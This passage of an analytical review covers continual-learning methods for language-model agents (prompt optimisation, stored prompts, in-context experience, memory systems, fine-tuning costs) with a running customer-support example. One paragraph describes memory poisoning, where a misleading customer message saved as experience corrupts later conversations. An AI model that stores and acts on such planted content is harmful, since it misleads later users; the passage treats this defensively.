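In the third sequence, the model predicts whether a company's share price will rise or fall in the 30 days after it files its annual report. The methods adapt to one year of filings at a time, from 2015 to 2020, with about 500 filings for training and 50 for testing in each year. Before adapting, Qwen3-8B is correct about half the time.

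*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports that SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62% by 2020, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 50%. Cartridges stayed at 55% to 58% on both. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. The study concludes that methods that stay close to their earlier state are best at picking up a weak signal that builds over time.

The 62% figure is too weak to support that conclusion. The last possible test on future years comes after the 2019 stage, when only the 50 filings from 2020 remain, so 62% means 31 right answers out of 50. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 31 right about 6% of the time. If eight methods were all guessing independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them would score that high.

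The climb is also hard to interpret because each point on the curve uses a different test set. The first covers 250 filings from five years, and the last covers 50 from one. Because share prices tend to move together, 50 filings from the same year contain less information than 50 independent cases. A model that favoured one answer could score well in a year when most shares moved that way.

The evidence that GEPA failed here is slightly better. Its edits added generic financial advice that an analyst might give in any year. The researchers also simulated trading on the predictions, using each year's prompt on the next year's filings, and trading with the tuned prompts earned less than trading with the original. Simply reading only seven sections of each report made a profit before the pandemic. But GEPA's task was harder than the researchers' if they chose those sections after seeing the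 returns.

### Tasks that build on each other

In the last setting, the agent changes its own environment. In a test version of Gmail, for example, it might create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to an email. A program checks the state of the app after each step, and a chain of steps succeeds only if every step does.

An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate at every chain length, including from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. Qwen3-8B completed no chains of three or more steps before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on successful runs by larger models, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. The two methods used different models and sources of experience, so these figures don't show which is better.

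This result counts against the study's general conclusion that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most settings. But the playbook was learned from 25 to 30 chains, and the researchers held none back for testing. The 14-point gain therefore shows that notes help an agent with chains it has already attempted, and is much weaker evidence that they help with new ones.

### Restoring an old prompt

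The company could reverse GEPA's loss on finance questions if it saved the finance prompt before tuning on biology. Restoring that prompt would recover the old score, because tuning changed only the prompt and the frozen model lost no ability.

Based on the scores from Liu and colleagues, sending each question to the version of the system saved right after the relevant stage would raise GEPA's average over the three domains from 40.6% to 48.6%. That is still below the 58.1% that SDFT reached without restoring any earlier version. GEPA also learned less at each stage.

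An operator can save old weights as well as old prompts, and so can undo either kind of adaptation. With the same treatment, GRPO's average would rise from 55.6% to 61.3%. Prompts are still smaller and easier to read than weights.

Even without a saved copy, a retrained model may still have skills that it no longer uses. Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, trained Qwen3-8B on several families of tool-using skills in turn. Partway through training on the third family, the model failed all 408 test requests from the second. When the researchers added the name of the right procedure to each request, it got 70% right. The original model got none right with the same hint, so the skill had survived the later training. But success with the hint fell from 77% to 59% over the first 20 steps of supervised fine-tuning on the third family, a decay that a saved prompt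 does not undergo.

Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of five families and froze it. A simple classifier chooses an adapter based on the words of a request, and it was correct 93% of the time. The system got 66% of requests exactly right, within two points of a model trained again on saved old examples. The five adapters together take up about 146 megabytes.

Keeping old examples works for prompts as well. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to tune a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard computing tasks, then added 10 new ones. The agent had two attempts at each task.

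| Prompt | First 12 tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| Tuned on the first 12 | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 24 of 44 |
| Tuned again on all 22 | – | – | 32 of 44 |

The first tuned prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and contained lessons about particular tasks, which may explain why it did poorly on new ones. Tuning on old and new tasks together more than made up the loss. The numbers are small, and the last row tests the prompt on the same tasks used to tune it. The researchers work for RELAI, whose optimiser came first in the comparison. That optimiser rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do, and the agent it tuned passed 34 of 44 attempts at the end. A company with a set of old tickets could apply the same rule to its own edits.

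### Choosing among stored prompts

If the company stores several prompts, it needs a way to choose one for each ticket. Earlier studies that trained a separate soft prompt for each task reported almost no forgetting. But *GRID* (2025) points out that they assumed each input came with a task label, which is often missing in practice.

An imperfect selector could still recover nearly all of the loss. In the rerun, the finance prompt scored 53.2% on finance questions and the final, biology-tuned prompt scored 28.1%. If a selector chose the finance prompt for 93% of these questions and the biology-tuned prompt for the rest, the expected score would be 0.93 × 53.2 + 0.07 × 28.1 ≈ 51.4%.

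Liu and colleagues built a system of this kind, called EFRE, which works without task labels:

1. A language model revises the current prompt after seeing how it did on three new examples. The revision must improve the score on those examples and on a validation set.
2. EFRE tests the revision on up to 20 earlier examples that the prompt handled well. If the revision keeps at least 90% of the old score, it replaces the prompt.
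3. If it fails this check, EFRE tries to revise each of the other stored prompts instead and accepts the first revision that passes.
4. If none passes, EFRE writes a new prompt and stores it alongside the others.

For each query, EFRE has a language model read the stored prompts and pick one. When Qwen3-8B wrote and selected the prompts as well as answering the queries, EFRE averaged 58.8% at the end of the three-domain sequence, far above GEPA and about level with the two self-distillation methods. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote and selected the prompts instead, Qwen3-8B's average rose to 63.1%, the highest in the comparison. The retraining methods had no help from a stronger model and, unlike EFRE, they could not keep old examples.

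This is good evidence that a frozen model can adapt to several domains in turn, but storing prompts contributes less to the success than the design suggests. One variant skipped the check on earlier examples, so every revision that improved the current scores replaced the old prompt, and the system never stored a second one. That single prompt lost an average of only 2.6 points on the two earlier domains after the biology stage, compared with 11.8 for GEPA. Something other than storing prompts must explain most of this difference, possibly EFRE's instruction to write reusable guidance instead of answers to particular questions.

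The check and the extra prompts did help the system learn. The gain on finance during its own stage was 34.1 points without them and 44.6 with them. The choice of prompt also mattered, though not hugely:

| How the system chose a prompt | Gain on finance | Gain on biology |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Small embedding model, 20 examples per prompt | 38.6 | 15.8 |
| Small embedding model, 50 examples per prompt | 44.3 | 19.3 |
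| Language model | 44.6 | 19.5 |
| Best answer after trying every prompt | 50.8 | 24.4 |

Random choice did surprisingly well, so many of the stored prompts must have been useful in more than one domain. The embedding model matched the language model once it had 50 examples per prompt, but with 20 it was hardly better than chance. A company with a few dozen past tickets for each prompt could therefore use the embedding model to choose prompts with little computation. The result in the last row depends on knowing which answer is right and benefits from luck over many attempts, so it is not a realistic target.

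*RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) stores separate sets of notes and examples, called branches, and uses a language model to assign each input to one. With a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised the average score on TRACE, a sequence of varied tasks, from 0.637 to 0.706. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, putting everything into a single branch reduced the score from 0.505 to 0.485, while leaving out the checked notes and examples reduced it to 0.439, so here too good notes mattered more than keeping them apart.

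Separating inputs can even hurt performance when examples are scarce. On a set of programming questions, Goel and colleagues' system split the inputs into about forty branches, most with fewer than ten examples, and scored below the unadapted model. Merging branches that used the same programming library did not fix this. The support company should probably not create a separate prompt for every product based on only a handful of tickets.

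### When the library grows

Many agents store instructions as "skills". The agent gets a list of skill names and short descriptions, and opens the full text of a skill when that skill seems relevant. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested what happens as this list grows. They gave three open models 82 tasks with the right skills available, then added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills.

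With no irrelevant skills present, the agents opened 73.6% of the right skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, they opened 27.4%, and in about half of all runs they opened none. They rarely chose a wrong skill instead. The same models still picked out 73.9% of the right skills when they only had to choose, so the drop came from having to choose while also working on the task.

The final results showed only part of the problem, because the share of tasks that the agents solved within three attempts fell less sharply, from 51.6% to 38.6%. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost as many with the longer list as with the shorter one, although the share of right skills it opened fell from 81% to 31%. A company that stores many prompts should therefore choose one in a separate step before the assistant starts work, and record which prompt each ticket received.

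The system should also keep a plain default prompt, which may be the safer choice when the selector's confidence is low. According to *The Router Within* (2026), an agent can perform worse with an ill-suited skill than with no skill.

### When the ticket looks the same

All these tests involve choosing between tasks that look different, as finance and biology questions usually do. But a ticket about a toaster reads the same before and after the refund change. If the company stored a 30-day prompt and a 14-day prompt, a selector that chose by topic could not tell which one applied. It would need the purchase date, just as the retrieval system for German law needed the date of the events.

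Storing prompts is most useful when old conditions return, such as when the holiday rush brings the same mix of complaints each winter. After a permanent policy change, the company can retire the old prompt once it has served the last customer entitled to 30 days.

Checks against old examples can interfere with such a change. EFRE keeps earlier successes for each prompt. If more than a tenth of them are late refunds approved under the old policy, a revision that refuses late refunds will fail the check. EFRE may then store the new rule in a second prompt and leave the old rule in the first, which the selector could still choose. Someone has to correct or delete those examples before running the update.

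## Can an agent adapt by keeping its own experience in context?

The methods so far mostly use examples or documents that someone has prepared. An agent that works through a stream of tasks can also keep a record of its own attempts in its prompt. Suppose the support assistant starts looking up orders in an undocumented company database. At first it has to search for the table that holds purchase dates, but a record of that search could let it go straight to the table next time. If the company later reorganises the database, the same record could mislead it. Learning an unfamiliar environment and noticing that a familiar one has changed are separate abilities, and researchers have tested the first far more thoroughly.

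### Learning an environment that stays the same

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: bugs in one code library, file tasks in AppWorld, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one financial database. The agent worked through each environment's tasks one at a time, in five random orders. It was scored on 16 parallel attempts at each task. It could then learn from those attempts and from further, unscored attempts at the same task. Because scoring came before learning, any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. By contrast, the test of the Gmail playbook used chains of steps that the agent had already attempted.

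The in-context method (ICL) pastes whole earlier attempts into the prompt, including the environment's responses and the final result. The prompt had room for about 76,000 tokens of past attempts, so the researchers needed one rule for which attempts to keep and another for what to do when the space ran out. They tried two versions of each rule, for four policies in total. The table shows mean success across the four environments.

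| Attempts kept | When the space is full | Frozen model | With GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| Best of each round, even if it failed | Drop the oldest | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Best of each round, even if it failed | Stop adding | 43.5% | 49.8% |
| One success per task | Drop the oldest | 47.9% | 50.3% |
| One success per task | Stop adding | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Even the worst of the four policies beat GRPO alone by 6.5 points, so the advantage of ICL doesn't depend on picking the best policy afterwards. The next table gives the results by environment, using the policy in the last row for ICL.

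| Environment | Unadapted | GRPO | ICL | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library (22 tasks) | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| AppWorld files (21) | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory (22) | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database (44) | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |

Adding GRPO to this policy improved it by only 2.2 points on average. It helped in 14 of the 20 runs, and four of the five losses came in AppWorld, so the average probably combines a real gain in the other three environments with a loss in AppWorld.

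Records of only a few tasks helped the agent considerably. Attempts at fixing the code library are long, and under one of the "stop adding" policies the space filled up after about four tasks. The agent did the remaining tasks with records of about three in its prompt, yet it averaged 35.6% over the whole sequence, compared with 13.4% without any records. In AppWorld, the 21 tasks are three variants each of seven templates, so two-thirds of them came after another variant of the same template, and an old attempt at one variant is almost a worked solution to another. This repetition may still be realistic for a support queue, where many tickets are also closely related.

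Allowing 16 attempts per task is less realistic. If an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time, it has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, and the policy can then keep that success. A support assistant gets one try per ticket, often with no automatic check of whether it worked. It would collect successes much more slowly, and GRPO would have no other attempts at the same ticket to compare.

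### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With earlier attempts in its prompt, the agent searched the code less, almost stopped consulting AppWorld's documentation, and looked around the laboratory less often. Its successful attempts also became shorter. We would expect these changes if the agent was reusing what it knew about the environment.

But it also skipped steps that depend on the current task. In the financial database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without first running a trial query. Its success rate and its share of wrong submissions both rose there, which was possible because it left fewer attempts unfinished. Training with GRPO alone preserved more of the trial queries.

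With GRPO added to ICL on stored experience, the agent resumed some of its checks but not its lookups. In one AppWorld task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways. In one attempt with ICL alone, it requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted. In an attempt with GRPO added, it calculated $29.75, read back the requests it had sent, and then submitted. With ICL alone, the agent inspected the result before finishing in 1 of 16 attempts at this task and succeeded in 10. With GRPO added, it inspected the result in 7 of 16 and succeeded in all 16.

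One plausible explanation is that a record of a successful attempt makes its shortcuts look safe, while GRPO penalises a shortcut whenever it leads to a worse score. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that their measurements don't show that the extra checks caused the extra successes. To find out, someone would have to force or forbid the checks and compare the results.

### A test that training won

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *CLaaS* (June 2026). They tested Qwen3-8B on 100 scenarios, each with several rules to follow, while another model wrote messages meant to make it break them. The second model adjusted its messages after each failed attempt. The right behaviour never changed, so this was a covariate shift, although an unusually hostile one.

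The unadapted model followed its rules in 27.2% of cases. By the end, the model followed them in 24.1% of cases with in-context learning (ICL) and in 43.9% to 75.2% with three training methods. These final figures include scenarios the model had already learned from. On scenarios it had not yet encountered, ICL averaged 28.3% and the training methods 37.0% to 61.2%, so the advantage of training carried over to new cases.

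However, the ICL method in this study was weak. Its records contained the opponent's message, a verdict and some feedback, but not the model's own reply, so the prompt never included an example of a good answer. The whole prompt was also limited to 20,000 tokens, about a quarter of what Mirtaheri's agent had for experience alone. In the best training method, self-distillation, the teacher copy had access to a successful reply, so the two methods also differed in the information they used.

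The two studies also required different kinds of learning. Working with a code library requires remembering facts, such as where a function is, and a record can supply them. In the CLaaS scenarios, every case had a new combination of rules, and only a general habit of putting the rules first carried over. Training may be a better way to teach that habit. The training method also mattered a great deal. Self-distillation scored highest in CLaaS but scored 27.1% in Mirtaheri's test, slightly below the unadapted model.

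CLaaS learned from a single pass through each scenario. This is closer to real use than GRPO's training, which needs several attempts at the same task.

### Measuring what experience adds

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models, and some of the test environments change partway through. The benchmark's six tasks are monitoring radio channels, fixing bugs, estimating patients' survival from a series of medical studies, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 problems.

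A good score on such a sequence doesn't show that a system learned anything. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history won about 340 big blinds (the unit of betting), but it won 317 when it played every hand with no memory of the others. The researchers therefore measure gain over the stateless baseline, as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

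If the assistant scores 0.20 without experience and 0.40 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, had an average gain of 25.4%, ranging from 3% on poker to 71% on sales forecasting.

The researchers conclude that plain ICL, which keeps the whole history, outperforms systems built to manage memory. Their own figures support this only in part. Five of the systems used GPT-5.4. One was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had an average gain of 14.6%. The other four were plain ICL; Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant ones; a notepad that the model rewrites itself; and ACE, the itemised playbook. For these four, applying the formula to the published totals gives the gain on each task:

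| Task | ICL | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio channels | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 7% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Patient survival | −2% | −3% | −48% | 13% |
| Database | 24% | 36% | 19% | 7% |
| Poker | −4% | −2% | 0% | 0% |
| Sales | 57% | 42% | 53% | 13% |
| Average | 20.1% | 20.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |

Mem0 and ICL improved by almost the same amount overall, at the same cost. Mem0 did better on the database and bug tasks, while ICL did better on the radio channel and sales tasks. ICL ended with a higher score because its baseline was higher, so that score is not evidence that it learned better.

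The notepad's poor average comes almost entirely from its result on patient survival with GPT-5.4. Without its memory, the notepad system scored 1.38 on that task, compared with 0.99 for plain GPT-5.4 without its history and 0.38 for ACE without its playbook. All three baselines are the same model with nothing remembered, and the researchers ran each only once, so much of the difference may be noise. Without that task, the averages are 24% for ICL, 25% for Mem0, 19% for the notepad and 8% for ACE. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained more than ICL, 9.4% against 6.2%.

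These results are fairly strong evidence against ACE, at least for this model, but weak evidence against memory systems in general. ACE also cost more than three times as much to run as ICL. The researchers tested no system that updates its weights, so the benchmark doesn't show whether training would have done better. The figures date from June 2026, and newer models may well learn more from experience.

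### When the database changes

The database task is the closest to the support company's problem. The agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. It gets no description of the database, whose column names are obscure and whose prices are in cents for one group of products and dollars for the others. A correct answer earns 1 point minus 1/15 for each exploratory query, and a wrong answer earns nothing. After question 20, a migration changes four things:

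- Electronics products get a new column of updated prices, but the old column stays.
- Office products get a new column for verified purchases, filled in for only 70% of reviews.
- The dates of reviews of musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old dates disappear.
- One table gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some rows, and a new table takes over its role.

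The old price column is more dangerous than a missing table, which could at least produce an error. A query that worked before the migration still runs, but it returns an outdated price. The agent has no reason to look for a new column unless feedback or its own check shows that the answer was wrong.

Stored experience makes such a check less likely. An agent with a good record of the database saves queries by not exploring, as Mirtaheri's agent did, but exploring is how it would find the new column. The agent then bases another answer, and another stored record, on the old column. Checking would often be worthwhile even under this benchmark's scoring, which penalises every query. If one query can reliably reveal and correct an outdated belief, making that query raises the expected score whenever the chance that the belief is outdated exceeds 1 in 15, or about 7%.

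Asawa and colleagues report that agents often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They don't give separate scores for the questions after the migration. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored highest, with 22.1 out of 40 points. Since the first half is worth at most 20 points, it must have earned at least 2 in the second half, but we can't tell much more from the total about how well it adapted.

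They split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems, when the agent can also learn from the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with ICL had almost no stability. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well to new information.

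Stability usually means keeping old skills, and plasticity means acquiring new ones, but the benchmark defines both more narrowly. In the database task, stability depends on questions 1 and 21, and only question 21 can contribute because the agent has no experience at question 1. If the agent kept using the old price column from question 22 to question 30, its plasticity score would fall, even though the cause was an old belief. Neither score isolates the agent's ability to notice a change.

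The paper's examples of failure come from other tasks and show different problems. In sales forecasting, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. One round later it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. It was overreacting to the latest feedback, which is nearly the opposite of clinging to an old belief. In the survival task, an agent ignored relevant evidence from earlier studies and submitted the same three numbers for 28 of 36 groups of patients.

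An agent can therefore rely on its records too much or too little, and a larger memory fixes neither problem. It also matters which records the agent keeps once its memory is full. The best-scoring policy in Mirtaheri's test was to stop adding records at that point. That worked in a stable environment, but if the memory had filled up before a migration, the agent would have kept only records of the old database. Dropping the oldest records scored 1.5 points lower in that test but would be much safer for the support company.

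The company could also use the stateless baseline to check whether the stored experience still helps, by running some tickets both with and without it. If the agent starts to do better without it, the records are probably out of date.

### When old experience misleads

Experience can also hurt an agent's performance when nothing in it is false. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent based on Qwen-Plus practise one kind of task 200 times, then a related kind 200 times, with a single memory for both. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent first practised putting an object somewhere, then putting a clean object somewhere. In BabyAI, a grid of rooms, it first practised a mixture of going to objects, picking them up and opening doors, then finding an object. The memory held either full transcripts of earlier attempts or a few general insights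 a language model had drawn from them. The table shows success on the second kind of task.

| | No memory | Transcripts, second task only | Transcripts, both tasks | Insights, second task only | Insights, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 54% | 80.5% | 71% | 65.5% | 72% |
| BabyAI | 49% | 53.5% | 46% | 46% | 55% |

Transcripts worked best when they all came from the same kind of task, which fits Mirtaheri's good results with them. Adding transcripts from the other kind made the agent worse in both environments. In ALFWorld, the older transcripts show the agent taking an object and putting it down, without the cleaning step that the new task requires. Success fell by 26 points on the 46 test tasks that the agent had failed without any memory, but rose slightly on the tasks it could already do.

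Hu and colleagues conclude that insights are safer to reuse. The direction of the effect is convincing because insights from the first task helped in both environments. In ALFWorld, however, the two kinds of memory ended up level, and insights had more room to improve because they had started out worse. With 100 test tasks and two runs per condition, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

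Suppose the support company starts requiring a serial number before any refund. A transcript of a refund from last month would closely match a new request but leave out the new step. A general note such as "check the current refund requirements before approving" would still apply.

New insights can also crowd out older ones during retrieval. In one version of the experiment, the agent stored every insight separately and retrieved the three that best matched the wording of its current task. After it had practised finding objects in BabyAI, its memory was full of nearly identical advice about searching a grid. Success on the earlier mixture of tasks fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, although the memory still held every insight about them. Hu and colleagues present this version as the best at transferring experience to the new task, where insights from the earlier tasks raised success from 32% to 47%.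 But with both sets of experience, the agent did slightly worse on each kind of task than it had with no memory (70% on the earlier tasks and 49% on BabyAI).

Other researchers have described the same difficulty. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) cites evidence that unlimited growth of memory harms agents, because errors in old records spread to new ones. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) group records that follow the same underlying procedure and extract reusable skills from each group, which they report reduces forgetting. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that free-text notes become outdated or contradictory and are hard to check, so it stores experience as executable code. Code can fail visibly when a table disappears, but it would still run on an outdated price column. Grouping similar records doesn't show which of two contradictory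 ones is current unless the records are dated.

Experience from a different environment can also help or hurt. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved stored attempts between their environments, records from each of the other three environments improved results in the code library but worsened them in AppWorld.

### Is a stored note learning?

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that an agent with a frozen model never learns in the full sense. It resembles a person who writes every lesson in a diary. Even if the diary is excellent, the person knows no more than before without it. *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark from October 2026, defines continual learning more broadly to include updates to an agent's stored state, whether or not its weights change.

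The choice of word matters little to the support company, but Xu and colleagues also make a claim about performance. Suppose a field has k basic concepts and each question combines two of them, so there are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. The agent's memory holds worked examples of n different pairs. It answers those correctly, and on pairs it hasn't seen, the frozen model is right with probability at most a. To reach an overall accuracy of t, which is higher than a, the memory needs

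n ≥ N × (t − a) ÷ (1 − a)

With 40 concepts there are 780 pairs. If the model is right on 60% of unseen pairs and the company wants 90% overall, it needs at least 780 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 585 stored examples. Doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples this requirement. A suitable learner that picks up the underlying rule could need far fewer examples, because its requirement depends on the rule's complexity rather than the number of pairs.

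The number of examples required depends on a, the model's accuracy on unseen pairs. If the model gets 85% of them right, the requirement drops to 260 examples, and at 90% no examples are needed. Longer contexts, better choice of examples or a stronger model can all raise a. So can a rule written in plain words, such as "Refunds close after 14 days for every product", which covers every pair of product and request. Xu and colleagues accept all of this, and say that their theorem does not apply when the complete system already reaches the target. The comparison also assumes that fine-tuning a language model will find the right rule from a few examples, which is not guaranteed. They acknowledge that nobody has yet run the decisive experiment, a comparison on frontier models with equal computing budgets.

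Their security argument applies more directly to a support queue. Normally a misleading message from a customer affects one conversation, but if the assistant saves it as experience, it can affect later ones. If 1 message in 1,000 leaves a harmful record that nobody removes, the chance of at least one such record after 1,000 messages is 63%. A queue that receives fifty messages a day reaches 1,000 in 20 days. An operator can delete a harmful record only after someone finds it.

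Xu and colleagues recommend combining stored notes with occasional, carefully checked training. A month earlier, *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a similar design that combines a core model, a working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory for facts and experiences. While the agent is working, it learns only by adding to its long-term memory, and these additions take effect immediately. In quiet periods, the system reviews those memories, trains the core model on what is worth keeping, and compresses or deletes the rest.

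The argument for combining memory with training is that each makes up for the other's weakness. Infrequent training limits forgetting, and moving lessons into the weights keeps the memory from growing indefinitely. Waiting between training runs also leaves time to find out which lessons last. For example, a month of experience with the old refund window should not go into the weights the week before the window changes.

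This is only a proposal, and Mirtaheri's combination of ICL and GRPO tests it only partly, because it trained the model after every round instead of occasionally. When the researchers removed the stored attempts from a combined system, the trained weights alone still beat the original model in three environments, on tasks the agent had already met, but did worse than the original in AppWorld. Training a model with stored attempts in the prompt can evidently leave it dependent on them, so a company that wants to remove them later should test the model without them first.

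## When is it worth moving an adaptation from the prompt into the weights?

Training an adaptation into a model costs money once, while keeping it in the prompt adds a small cost to every call. Which is cheaper depends largely on how many calls the system handles before the adaptation goes out of date.

### The break-even point

Suppose retraining costs $500, and the adapted prompt adds 8,000 tokens to each call at $1 per million tokens. Then

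calls to break even = cost of retraining ÷ (extra tokens per call × price per token)

which is 500 ÷ 0.008 = 62,500 calls. Many providers also offer a discount on cached tokens, meaning text at the start of a prompt that the system has processed recently and can reuse. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, breaking even takes 625,000 calls.

| | Without a cache | With a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the extra tokens per call | $0.008 | $0.0008 |
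| Calls to recover $500 | 62,500 | 625,000 |
| Time at 50 tickets a day | 3.4 years | 34 years |
| Time at 50,000 tickets a day | 30 hours | 12.5 days |
| Saved over 50,000 calls | $400 | $40 |

If the distribution shifts every 50,000 calls and each shift makes the training obsolete, retraining never pays for itself in either case. But real shifts usually depend on elapsed time rather than the number of calls, which favours retraining in a busy system. With a new policy every 90 days, the company with fifty tickets a day would save at most $36 between policies, while one with fifty thousand a day would save $36,000, or $3,600 with a cache.

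A shift also rarely makes everything in the prompt obsolete. If 7,900 of the 8,000 tokens explain how to write a good reply and 100 state the refund policy, the company could train the model on the first part and keep the policy in the prompt. The company could then change the policy without retraining the model.

The strongest models cost more. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices per million tokens of $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $12.50 for writing to the cache. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for this model, but if it did, a $500 retraining run would break even at those rates after 6,250 calls without a cache and about 62,500 with one. A single reuse more than recovers the extra charge for writing to the cache, provided the next ticket arrives before the cache expires.

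### What the formula leaves out

A team can't move an adaptation into the weights, whatever its budget, if it has no access to them. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, according to its *Deprecations* page. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop accepting new training jobs even from active customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano in April 2025 and set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for its fine-tuned versions, so none could last much more than 18 months.

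A company that depends on a closed model can still train the parts around it, such as the retriever. Jiang and colleagues cite retrieval studies in which this approach matched the accuracy of training the agent itself with far fewer examples, although the studies also differed in other ways. The company can also switch to an open model and train that, but the comparison must then include any difference in quality between the two models.

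Several other costs can outweigh the token savings:

- Labelling: If training needs 300 more labelled tickets than the prompt did, at $2 each, the one-off cost rises from $500 to $1,100 and the break-even point to 137,500 calls.
- Hosting: If a separate model costs $24 a day more to run, the company needs 3,000 calls a day just to cover that, or 30,000 with a cache.
- Delay: Those 300 tickets take six days to arrive at fifty a day. If the outdated rule spoils 5% of replies, 15 customers get a wrong answer in the meantime.
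- Testing: A retrained model can change its behaviour on any ticket, so the company has to check old cases as well as new ones. It should also check for memorised customer details.

Accuracy can matter more than all of these. If a wrong reply costs $5 in staff time, raising accuracy by one percentage point saves 5 cents per call, about six times the uncached token saving. A loss of 0.16 points would cancel the token saving, and the company would need a very large labelled sample to detect a loss that small. Saving tokens is therefore a weak reason for a small company to retrain, and the company needs good evidence that training would improve the replies.

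### Does a longer prompt make answers worse?

One reason to expect better replies after training is that a long prompt can itself reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and irrelevant text in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite all the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 knowledge questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

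To rule out distraction, they then hid the text between the information and the question from the model, so that only the distance between the two changed. The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | No gap | 7,500 hidden tokens | 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three stored numbers | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
| Knowledge questions | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
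| Writing code | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 |

The middle column is close to the 8,000-token prompt in the example. But Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and Du and colleagues connect the problem to a position bias that models acquire in training, which better training could reduce. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same year, lost at most 7 points on the same four tasks with 30,000 blank tokens in the gap.

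*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers more models and longer inputs. It had 26 models answer questions about documents, and their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One model lost no accuracy.

How much performance drops on long inputs depends on the task. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score for finding particular items was 85.0 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 49.7 over the full range. On classification from a long list of labelled demonstrations, it averaged 98.3 over the full range. *LEAPS* (2026), which covers 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, found that recall held fairly steady as inputs grew, while tracking a series of changes got steadily worse. Learning a pattern from examples improved at first, because strong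 models could use the extra data, and then declined.

Current frontier models have largely solved simple lookup in long prompts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.3% on a test with eight similar items hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On harder tasks, accuracy still falls as the prompt gets longer. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at following links through a network described in 256,000 tokens, but 79.4 at a million. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models could do well at 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed as the tasks became harder.

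For an 8,000-token prompt, the most relevant recent evidence is *General Decision Models* (2026), which tested Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three became less accurate as the input got longer, and they made the least use of evidence in the middle of it. It is unclear whether the newest closed models perform any worse at 8,000 tokens than at shorter lengths.

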